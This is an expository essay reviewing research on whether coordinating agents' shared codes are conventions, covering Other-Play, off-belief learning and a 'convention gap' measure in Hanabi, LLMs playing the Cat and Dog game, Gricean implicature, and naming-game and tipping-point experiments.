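This is the driving game again, played by designers. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play produced both kinds of agent.

Most people would probably repeat, as Lewis's account of precedent suggests. Treutlein and colleagues think a shared preference for simplicity could justify that. They also give a solution that doesn't need such a preference, in which the designers agree on a function that ranks policies, and each trains several policies and keeps the one that ranks highest. The researchers proved that this solves the label-free problem, and in practice they ranked policies with a neural network whose weights were random but fixed. Other random weights would have worked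 as well, so if designers adopted this ranking because they expected each other to use it, the ranking would be a convention about how to train agents.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free problem doesn't capture what researchers want, because its best solution relies on the kind of arbitrary choice researchers were trying to avoid. They propose that designers share only general ideas and not seeds, settings or code, though they admit the distinction is vague.

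Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained with different implementations of Other-Play could coordinate in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They wrote 22 implementations, which differed in details such as the number of network layers and how the learning rate changed, and trained each with eight seeds. They dropped the 11 that scored below 5 in self-play so that weak play would not distort the comparison. In the other 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Other-Play's results therefore don't seem to depend on designers sharing these details. However, one team wrote every implementation, so the test could not show whether separate teams would understand Other-Play in the same way.

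### Other reasons for a gap

Wolski and colleagues excluded weak implementations, which removed one possible source of low cross-play scores. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play scores, namely poor training, an inability to cope with unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions.

Separately trained agents can fail to coordinate just because they face unfamiliar situations, as a guessing game shows. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb for Bob, who must guess the animal. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell the animal from whether the number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on anything. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed with new partners, because they had learned only about the bulbs that their own partners lit. A Bob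 trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with the Alices from all ten runs.

Gessler and colleagues looked for the same problem in *Overcooked*. They still trained each agent only in self-play, but started its games from situations that had come up between agents from different runs. This cut the gap from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen, from 104 to 44 in another and from 118 to 71 in a ring-shaped one. They attribute most of the original failures to unfamiliar situations. This explanation is convincing for the first kitchen but less so for the ring, where most of the gap remained. Agents that prefer to go round in opposite directions, as some of Zhang and colleagues' did, would have a gap even if they had seen every situation.

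### Closing the gap without changing the rules

A small gap is just as hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 ways and measured how often each agent's new partner would have made the same move as its usual one. This rate correlated with the cross-play score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training method. A small gap may therefore mean only that separate runs produced similar agents, and either the rules or a shared bias in training can cause that similarity.

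Forkel and colleagues removed most of the gap in Hanabi by raising one training setting, the bonus agents get for keeping their choices random, well above its usual level. Many learning methods include a small bonus of this kind so that agents continue to explore. In the researchers' three-option game, a partner who chooses completely at random makes options 1 and 2 worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 each, while option 3 is worth 1. An agent whose partner stays close to random therefore learns to prefer option 3. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action.

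They proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that no symmetry changes this policy. (They had originally claimed this for training with noisy estimates too, but found a mistake in that part of the proof.)

In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a bonus of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus of 0.05, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, slightly above the previous cross-play record of 24.30. With four players, the same change raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

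The rules of Hanabi were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the gap disappeared. Pairs of agents with the small bonus also scored 24.51 by playing in ways that strangers often can't follow. The high-bonus agents' shared style of play therefore has alternatives that work about as well, which makes it at least partly conventional, even though the two-player gap is only 0.03.

Pairing agents trained with different algorithms makes a shared bias easier to detect. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) treats play between algorithms as a separate measure from cross-play within one algorithm, and either score can be higher. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, SAD agents averaged 14.12 with each other and 11.32 with agents from two other methods. VDN agents, from one of those methods, averaged 7.70 with each other and 9.97 with agents from the other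 two.

### Cat or dog?

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave large language models coordination problems. In one, Cat and Dog, a wall separates Alice from Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog and makes one move, and then Bob can guess the animal or decline. They share the score.

| Alice's move | Bob's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Quits** | none | 1 |
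| **Turns a light on or leaves it off** | guesses correctly | 10 |
| **Turns a light on or leaves it off** | guesses wrongly | −10 |
| **Turns a light on or leaves it off** | declines | 0.5 |
| **Removes the wall, at a cost of 5** | names the animal he sees | 5 |

The light allows two codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog". The players earn 10 if they use the same code and lose 10 if they use different ones. If Bob always guesses and Alice thinks he shares her code with probability *p*, using the light is worth 20*p* − 10 to her. Removing the wall earns a certain 5, so the light is better only if *p* is above 3/4. Strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall, and Bob then only has to name the animal he sees. But the rules don't enforce this plan, because partners who already shared a code would leave the wall in place and earn 10.

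Forkel and colleagues' method has trouble with some versions of this game. When the penalty for removing the wall was 3, a large bonus for randomness led Alice to remove it. When the penalty was 8, removing the wall was still the best plan for strangers and would have earned 2, but Alice quit for a reward of 1. She did so because the bonus made Bob act too randomly for her to rely on him to name the animal in front of him.

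Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that played both roles, and told them that the aim was to do well with independently written programs. The last column of the table gives the results after all the models received the same written advice about coordination.

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs | With other models' programs, after shared advice |
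|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 | 4.72 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 | 4.50 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 | 4.44 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 | 4.72 |

Each model wrote only six programs, and the second column of scores comes from three pairings per model, so the differences there are rough. Still, someone who tested only Gemini's programs would find no gap and might wrongly conclude that the rules of the game settled what the light meant.

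Hayler and colleagues also had models play directly, choosing one move at a time. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but then reasoned that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Their codes conflicted, and they lost 10 points.

Some other failures didn't involve a clash of codes. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob couldn't tell which one it was. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. In that case it turned the light on for either animal, so the information did not help it settle on a code.

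Newer models did not do consistently better. As the researchers raised the amount of reasoning from low to high, the share of games in which Alice removed the wall rose from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5, from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5 and from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe plan nearly every time.

The written advice tells a model to avoid any signalling convention that it could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles that it could reverse. This test is close to Lewis's condition 5, but here meeting it is a reason to avoid the convention. With the advice, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings, with five games per pairing. Without it, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. Developers would have to agree to use this advice, just as designers have to agree on Other-Play.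 They could instead agree that "on" means cat, which would earn 10 here but wouldn't help in other games.

Avoiding every replaceable convention can also lower scores. Another of the games has two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 in it because most of them matched the action letters to the card numbers in the same order. The opposite order would have worked too, so the code was arbitrary, and the models chose it because they read the labels the same way. After the advice, the average fell to 7.10, below the safe choice's 8.

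The models lost even more in a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, where partners had time to establish a code. Without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. When given the advice, both took the safe 5 in every round and finished with 50.

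## How much of a hint's meaning comes from the rules of the game?

When two Hanabi agents from different training runs score badly together, it may mean that they use different codes, but the score doesn't show what those codes are or when the agents rely on them. Researchers can examine this more closely in Hanabi because the rules fix exactly what a hint reveals. If Ben names green and points to Ada's second card, she learns that this card is green and that her other four are not. By counting the cards on the table and in Ben's hand, she can also work out which green cards are left. All of this is *literal information*, which follows from the rules whatever Ben's reasons for giving the hint.

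A player may conclude more from a hint than the rules guarantee. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of partners who name a card's colour only if it can be played at once. To them, "green" also means "play this card".

### Agents that take hints literally

Hu and colleagues wanted agents that play well without assuming any shared code. Their method, off-belief learning, trains a policy π₁ to make an artificial assumption about the past. At every turn, the agent acts as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen all the earlier actions, and as if π₁ will choose all the later ones. In simplified form, it values an action *a* at

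Q(*a*) = average over the hidden cards of [reward for *a* + value of continuing with π₁]

The average weights each possible set of hidden cards by how likely it would be if π₀ had made the earlier moves.

At level 1, π₀ picks legal moves at random. A random partner is about equally likely to name green whether or not Ada's green card is playable, so she learns only that the card is green. But she still expects Ben to act sensibly from now on, so it is worth giving him facts he can use.

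Hu and colleagues first tried this on the Cat and Dog game, in which Alice can signal with a light or lose 5 points to remove the wall. Bob assumes that Alice worked the light at random, so he still considers a cat and a dog equally likely. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he declines to guess and they get 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so the light is worth 0.5 to her. Quitting is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth a net 5, because Bob will then name the animal he sees. Level-1 agents from ten separate runs removed the wall and scored 5 when paired with each other. Agents trained only to do their best with a random partner chose to quit, because a random Bob would ignore the information.

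Since π₀ fixes the agents' beliefs in advance, they can't build a code by adapting to each other's accidental choices. Hu and colleagues proved that in games where players take turns, a given π₀ leads to only one π₁, as long as the agents choose with a fixed degree of randomness. The proof doesn't cover the driving game, because both players choose at once. In that game, off-belief learning can settle on either side of the road, just as self-play can. If Ada chose first, out of Ben's sight, the proof would apply, but this wouldn't help the drivers coordinate, because Ben would assume that she had chosen at random, and left and right would look equally good to him.

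The method can then build on its own results. Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, so it assumes that its partner's past hints came from a sensible player sharing useful facts. Level 3 uses level 2, and so on. In two-player Hanabi, the average scores were:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents from other runs | With a bot trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
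| **Level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| **Level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

Literal information is therefore enough to score nearly 21 of the 25 points. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards Level 1 played. Only the rank was known for another 28%, but Hu and colleagues inspected these plays and found that a card of that rank in any colour would have been safe. The higher levels, which add to the literal meaning of hints, score about three points more.

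### The convention gap

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a measure of how far play departs from literal information. The measure is how often a player's cards would be expected to fail given only the literal information, minus how often they actually fail.

Suppose hints have narrowed one of Ada's cards to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Ada can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in Ben's hand and the discard pile.

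| | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies in the deck** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Copies Ada can see** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copies left** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Playable?** | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Eight unseen cards fit the hints, and three of them are playable. If Ada knows nothing about her other cards, her card is equally likely to be any of the eight, so the *literal failure probability* is 5/8. If she knew that another card in her hand was the last red 2, seven would remain, two of them playable, and the probability would be 5/7. Because her other cards can affect the probability in this way, the researchers count every way of dealing her whole hand from the unseen cards.

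For *N* plays, the convention gap is

gap = (1/*N*) × Σ *pᵢ* − (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the literal failure probability of play *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If Ada made ten plays as risky as this one and only one failed, the gap would be 62.5% − 10%, or 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

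1. The shuffle is fair.
2. Ben's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the game then shows openly, such as which cards his hint points to.
3. Ada's choices depend only on what she has seen in the game, and not, for example, on a marked card.

The proof covers every shuffle that could have produced what Ada has seen. By condition 1, these shuffles were equally likely at the start. By condition 2, Ben was equally likely to act as he did under each of them, and by condition 3, so was Ada. The shuffles are therefore still equally likely, as the literal calculation assumes, so its answer is the true probability of failure. Some plays will go better than predicted and some worse, but the differences average out, however reckless Ada is.

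Ben meets condition 2 if he picks one of Ada's five cards at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. If she has two red cards, he names red with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, whatever else she holds. He doesn't quite meet it if he picks at random from all legal hints, because a more varied hand allows more hints and makes each one less likely. In simulations, random legal hints produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points. With partners who met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

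If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap over many games is therefore evidence that the partner's choices conveyed something beyond their literal content. A gap of zero is much less informative, because a player who plays only cards certain to succeed will have a gap of zero even with a partner who conveys a great deal.

### People, simple programs and off-belief agents

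Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of two-player games. Human pairs played the first set on the website hanab.live, and the researchers removed suspected bots. The second set, between people and AI partners, came from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues with 228 participants. For the third, the researchers simulated seven simple agents that follow fixed rules. For the fourth, they ran off-belief agents that Hu and colleagues had released, including a fifth level.

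| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human pairs** | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| **People with AI partners** | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| **Rule-based agents** | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| **Off-belief level 1** | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| **Off-belief level 2** | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| **Off-belief level 3** | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
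| **Off-belief level 4** | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| **Off-belief level 5** | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The human pairs failed about a sixth as often as the literal calculation predicts. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal failure probability, they would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. They took more literal risk than that strategy required and still failed less often, which is hard to explain unless they were using what their partners' choices conveyed.

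Several of the rule-based agents deliberately hinted playable cards, so the hints may have conveyed something extra despite these agents' small negative gap. The agents had little opportunity to benefit from it, because 82% of all their plays carried no literal risk and four of the seven never played a card that might fail.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play, either. The human pairs have a larger gap than Level 5 but average fewer points (18.52 versus 24.16).

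### Which hints carry the extra meaning?

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by what happened just before them. In the table, a "fresh" hint is one given immediately before the player played the card it pointed to.

| Situation | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | Human pairs: share of plays | Human pairs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh colour hint** | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
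| **Fresh rank hint** | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| **Earlier hint** | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| **No hint, newest card** | 0.8% | +23.5 | 2.9% | +48.8 |
| **No hint, older card** | 0.7% | +18.3 | 2.5% | +43.2 |

Plays that follow a fresh colour hint account for three quarters of level 5's gap. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, so the literal failure probability of these plays averages 41.1%, but only 0.8% fail. At level 1, the gap for such plays is only 1 point. To a first approximation, the higher levels have learned one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card.

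People use this rule about as successfully as level 5 does, but they also use one that the agents almost entirely lack, which Hanabi players call a finesse. A player hints one card to get the partner to play a different card from an agreed position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. The literal failure probability of these plays averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Plays that follow a colour hint about another card make up 2.64% of all human plays and 0.28% of level 5's.

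The finesse is a good candidate for a convention in Lewis's sense, since players could presumably have agreed on a different position. They also don't have to work it out during play, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions. Pairs with only one game together in the data still had a gap of 22.1 points. Fukushima and Puphal repeated the analysis on a second collection of games from the site and found almost the same pattern across situations, with a correlation of 0.97. This confirms the result for players who share this teaching, but not for Hanabi players in general.

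Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a finesse, in which a player hints one card to get its partner to play another. An agent trained this way interprets each hint as if an agent at a fixed lower level had given it, and a level-1 agent has no reason to give such a hint.

### Blocking a code

To test how much the agents depend on these codes, Fukushima and Puphal prevented level 5 from using them. Whenever the agent was about to make a play of a chosen type, the program blocked that play and took the agent's next-best action. The agents played the same 1,000 decks with and without the block. Because any interference can disrupt an agent, the researchers also blocked plays at random just as often.

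Blocking the most important type of play lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same rate. The difference of 0.12 could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Blocking the eight most important types together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the reductions from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77.

When the researchers stopped the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often used the hint to play it a turn later. Plays based on earlier hints rose from 34% to 66% of the total, the gap on those plays almost tripled, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When the researchers instead forbade playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the total gap shrank from 21.3 to 3.5.

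These losses are for agents that can't retrain, and retrained agents might lose less. The experiments also don't test whether the code is arbitrary. An agent that plays a card one turn late is still using the old code, so its success doesn't show that a different code would have worked.

### When the partner is simply helpful

The convention gap can arise without a convention, as Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge. They paired two of the players from the earlier test with simulated partners who simply hinted playable cards, and the gaps ranged from 1.15 to 15.50 points.

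Ada's card with a literal failure probability of 5/8 illustrates how this can happen. Suppose Ben would give her the hint 80% of the time if the card were playable, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The probability that she can play it rises from 3/8 to

(3/8 × 0.8) / (3/8 × 0.8 + 5/8 × 0.1) = 0.83

and the chance of failure drops from 62.5% to about 17%. The two have not agreed on a code. Hints are scarce, so Ben spends them where they are most useful, and Ada takes this into account.

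The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in 1975. He called what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of their words an *implicature*. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* gives the example "Some of her pets are cats", which listeners usually take to mean that not all of them are. A helpful speaker who knew they were all cats would have said so. Reboul and Stateva (2019), in *Scalar Implicatures*, explain that Grice wanted to avoid giving words extra meanings. If listeners can infer "not all", "some" doesn't need a second meaning.

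Rational speech act models turn this into a calculation. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) describes the usual chain, which starts with a literal listener, L₀, who knows only what the words mean. A speaker, S₁, chooses words that would inform this listener, and a second listener, L₁, works backwards from the speaker's choice. In a simple version,

S₁(words | state) ∝ L₀(state | words)

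L₁(state | words) ∝ S₁(words | state) × P(state)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(state) is how likely the state was beforehand. (Fuller versions also allow for the effort of saying something longer.)

Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one where all of the pets are cats and one where only some are. "Some" is literally true in both, so the literal listener who hears it gives each case a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only in the first, so the literal listener who hears it gives that case a probability of 1. If all the pets are cats, the speaker chooses between "all" and "some" in proportion to these probabilities, 1 and 1/2, and so says "some" one time in three. If only some are cats, the speaker always says "some". When the second listener hears "some", it weighs 1 against 1/3 and gives a probability of 3/4 to the case where only some are cats.

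Hu and colleagues point out that off-belief learning builds a similar hierarchy for more complicated games. A level 1 agent resembles the literal listener but also plans ahead, and agents at each later level interpret actions by reasoning about the level below.

People seem to make such inferences with unfamiliar partners. Eger and colleagues built three AI partners. Outer gave people information they lacked. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular action, and Full also interpreted the person's hints as prompts for particular actions. The literal failure probability of the cards people played was similar with all three, at 38–41%. But people's plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full, which was 6.2, 20.2 and 24.1 points below the literal probability. Among people who had played with more than one partner, this gap was 16 to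 20 points larger with either intent-based partner than with Outer. Half of the participants played at most two games, so most had little time to develop a code with a partner.

The pattern was very different for cards that no hint had pointed to. People with AI partners failed on 84.3% of these plays, compared with 72.2% predicted from literal information alone, while human pairs failed on only 22.3%, compared with a predicted 68.5%. These results fit the idea that people can infer the point of a direct hint from an unfamiliar partner but need a shared code for a finesse. The comparison is confounded, though, because the two groups were different people and those in the 2017 study may never have learned the finesse.

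Even if helpfulness and good reasoning are enough to find a hint's extra meaning, the rules don't enforce that meaning, because competent partners can reason to different depths. In Fukushima and Puphal's tests, level 1 averages 21.09 with a copy of itself and level 5 averages over 24, but the two average only 19.33 together. When level 5 plays a card right after a colour hint from level 1, it fails 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when the hint comes from another level 5. Its gap on these plays is 14.1 points instead of 40.3.

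Level 1's hints are helpful and carry some information beyond their literal content, but level 5 infers too much from them. Its interpretation is correct only if its partner reasons similarly. Inference from a speaker's intentions is therefore a third possible source of a hint's meaning, which the rules do not require and which need not be arbitrary.

### Inference can turn into convention

The same behaviour can result from inference or convention. Listeners might take "some" to mean "not all" because they infer it from a literal meaning of "at least some", or because "some" literally means "some but not all". In *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018) model populations whose members differ both in what their words mean and in whether they reason about each other. In the model, people who communicate well have more influence on the next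 generation, and learners pick up the language imperfectly. Brochhagen and colleagues conclude that loosely defined words and the habit of inferring the rest evolve together.

In *Modelling Cultural Evolution of Pragmatic Communication When Language Co-develops with Perspective-taking*, Kapron-King, Kirby and Woensdregt explain that simpler meanings are easier to learn, and that people who reason about each other can cope with the resulting ambiguity. In their own model, languages that rely on inference tend to emerge even when good communicators have no advantage. They attribute this to learners easily mistaking a literal speaker for one who reasons about listeners and gives the words different meanings, while being less likely to make the opposite mistake.

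If learners can't always tell inference from convention by watching speakers, researchers who watch Hanabi players will have the same trouble. Fukushima and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from the gap whether a player reads hints as instructions, follows a fixed rule to which the partner has adapted, or has learned how this partner tends to behave.

Philosophers of language disagree about how much of communication depends on convention and how much on inference. Harris reports in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism* that Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that many supposed inferences are previously unnoticed linguistic conventions. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, replies that children's language learning supports Grice's view that the intention to communicate is more basic than convention.

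The two may also be stages of one process. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) describes conventions as typically growing out of Grice's principles of rational communication. The model by Hawkins and colleagues shows how this could happen. A speaker who isn't sure which words a listener will understand starts with two words for the same object. After a few successes, the speaker is confident that either word would work alone, and drops one to save effort. The remaining word becomes the speaker and listener's usual name for the object, and although the speaker reasons sensibly throughout, which word remains is arbitrary.

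Evidence that players can infer a code doesn't settle whether the code is a convention, because another code might also have sustained itself. A code that is easy to infer may be what Simons and Zollman would call a more natural convention.

### Opposite codes

The clearest evidence that a code is arbitrary would be agents that do equally well with the opposite one. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents that come close. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3. Rank Bot, trained with Other-Play, hints "3", and its partner plays the card without knowing its colour. Color Bot hints "red". Agents trained the same way as Rank Bot averaged 22.81 points with it but only 4.05 with Color Bot.

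Cui and colleagues found agents like Color Bot hard to train until they added a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint. They later removed this reward and trained the agent for another 24 hours, and it still relied mainly on colour. This suggests that the colour code can persist without the extra reward, which matters more for Lewis's definition than how the code began. But they don't report Color Bot's score when paired with a copy of itself, so the two codes may not be equally good.

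The off-belief agents fill part of this gap. Level 4 averages 24.10 with itself, and Other-Play agents average 24.14. Level 4 does much better with Color Bot (21.78) than with Rank Bot (14.46). Both kinds of hint affect how level 4 plays, so its code isn't the exact opposite of Rank Bot's, and unfamiliar situations may account for some of the failures. Still, two groups of agents play almost equally well in incompatible ways, so the preference for colour or rank looks like a convention.

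Both codes still use a hint to mean "play the card I'm pointing to", and that shared meaning might follow from helpfulness alone. A hint can also make a partner play some other card, as with the finesse and the Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". But neither example is a complete alternative system in which hints never mean "play this one".

Off-belief learning could provide a better test. Researchers could replace the random π₀ with one that is slightly more likely to name the rank of a playable card, or to point to cards the partner should keep. If the higher levels then developed a different code and scored just as well, the original code would be a convention, however easy it is to infer. If they reached the original code from every starting point, this would be good evidence that the game favours it among players who reason this way.

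## Are the shared words that emerge in language games conventions?

The signals in Lewis's signalling game start out meaning nothing, unlike Hanabi hints, which have a literal meaning before anyone gives them. Any meaning the signals acquire must therefore come from the players or from how the players learn. Researchers have run games like this with simple learning rules, people, language models and neural networks, and the players usually end up using the same words as each other. Those words are conventions only if other words could have lasted in their place.

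### Learning a code with urns

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study a very simple kind of learner, which they describe using urns. The sender has one urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

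With two states, the players are right half the time at first. Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws *a* and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two *a* balls and one *b* ball, and the receiver's urn for *a* holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The next time state 1 comes up, they will succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 61%. In state 2 their chance has dropped to 42%, because *a* now tends to prompt act 1, but *b* has become the better signal. This one chance success favours the first code in both states, and a success with *b* would have favoured the second. Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that players who follow this rule eventually reach one of the two perfect codes.

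With three states and three signals, learning can get stuck. Suppose the sender uses *a* and *b* interchangeably for state 1, and *c* for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver does act 1 on *a* or *b*, and has to guess between acts 2 and 3 on *c*. They succeed every time in state 1 and half the time in the other two, which is two times in three overall. If the sender tried *b* for state 2, the receiver would do act 1, and the failed attempt would earn no new ball. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that learning has some chance of ending in any arrangement like this, where a state may have several signals, or several states may share a signal, but a state with several signals shares none of them. Chance decides which state gets the extra signal, so a code's defects can be arbitrary, just as its words are.

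### The naming game

In the naming game, a population has to agree on a name, and everyone both speaks and listens. *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* traces the game to Luc Steels, who wanted to test whether a language could organise itself instead of being a static system of rules. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes Steels's version, in which a speaker names one of several objects that both agents can see, and the hearer guesses which one. If the guess is wrong, the speaker points to the right object. Both may then strengthen or weaken their links between words and objects.

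In 2006 Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues published a minimal version, which became the standard model. Every agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object. At each step:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
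4. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

Here is a short run with four agents:

| Speaker and listener | Name | Ada's list | Ben's list | Cara's list | Dan's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada to Ben** | tib (invented) | tib | tib | | |
| **Cara to Dan** | mor (invented) | tib | tib | mor | mor |
| **Ben to Cara** | tib | tib | tib | mor, tib | mor |
| **Dan to Ada** | mor | tib, mor | tib | mor, tib | mor |
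| **Cara to Ada** | tib | tib | tib | tib | mor |
| **Ada to Dan** | tib | tib | tib | tib | mor, tib |
| **Ben to Dan** | tib | tib | tib | tib | tib |

When Cara spoke to Ada, she was equally likely to say "mor". If she had, both would have deleted "tib", and only Ben would still have used it.

The rules treat all names alike, so any name could become the shared one. But they give the agents no reason to conform. An agent that has deleted every name except "tib" says "tib" because it has no other name left.

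### How many people does it take to change a word?

In experiments with people, players have a reason to agree, because they earn money by doing so. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli had people play the game in pairs, without seeing what the rest of the group was doing. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups settled on one name when everybody could meet everybody, but not when players met only their neighbours on a simple lattice or only four randomly assigned partners.

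In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) then tested whether a minority could replace an established name. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 participants, who were paid to agree. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to push a different one. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* reports that minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% failed, while minorities of 25% or more succeeded.

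The same people came to use another name, which is good evidence that the first was arbitrary. The dissenters never stopped using the new name, so the experiment doesn't directly show that it would have lasted without them. But once everyone is using it, each person has the same reason to keep it as they had to keep the old one.

It may seem odd that a quarter of the group is enough. Someone who knew what everyone was doing would keep the old name until more than half had left it. But players see only their own recent partners. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last five partners used, and a share *c* of a large population are dissenters. The total share *s* using the new name stops growing when

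*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵)

where the last bracket is the chance that at least three of five partners used it. If 10% are dissenters, only about 1% of the others use the new name at any time. Above about 16.5%, the equation has no solution short of everyone switching, because each convert makes further converts more likely. With longer memories the threshold rises towards one half. Published models put it anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on their assumptions.

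### Populations of language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used copies of a language model in place of people. The program paired agents at random but told each one only that it was Player 1 in a 100-round game with Player 2. In one version, both players had to choose F or J. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so, as in the driving game, the better choice was whichever one the other player was more likely to make. The prompt listed the results of earlier rounds and instructed the model to examine them and maximise its own score.

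Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 and three generations of Llama, and with each model the whole population reached agreement. Populations also reached agreement with differently worded prompts, with numbers and with nonsense strings.

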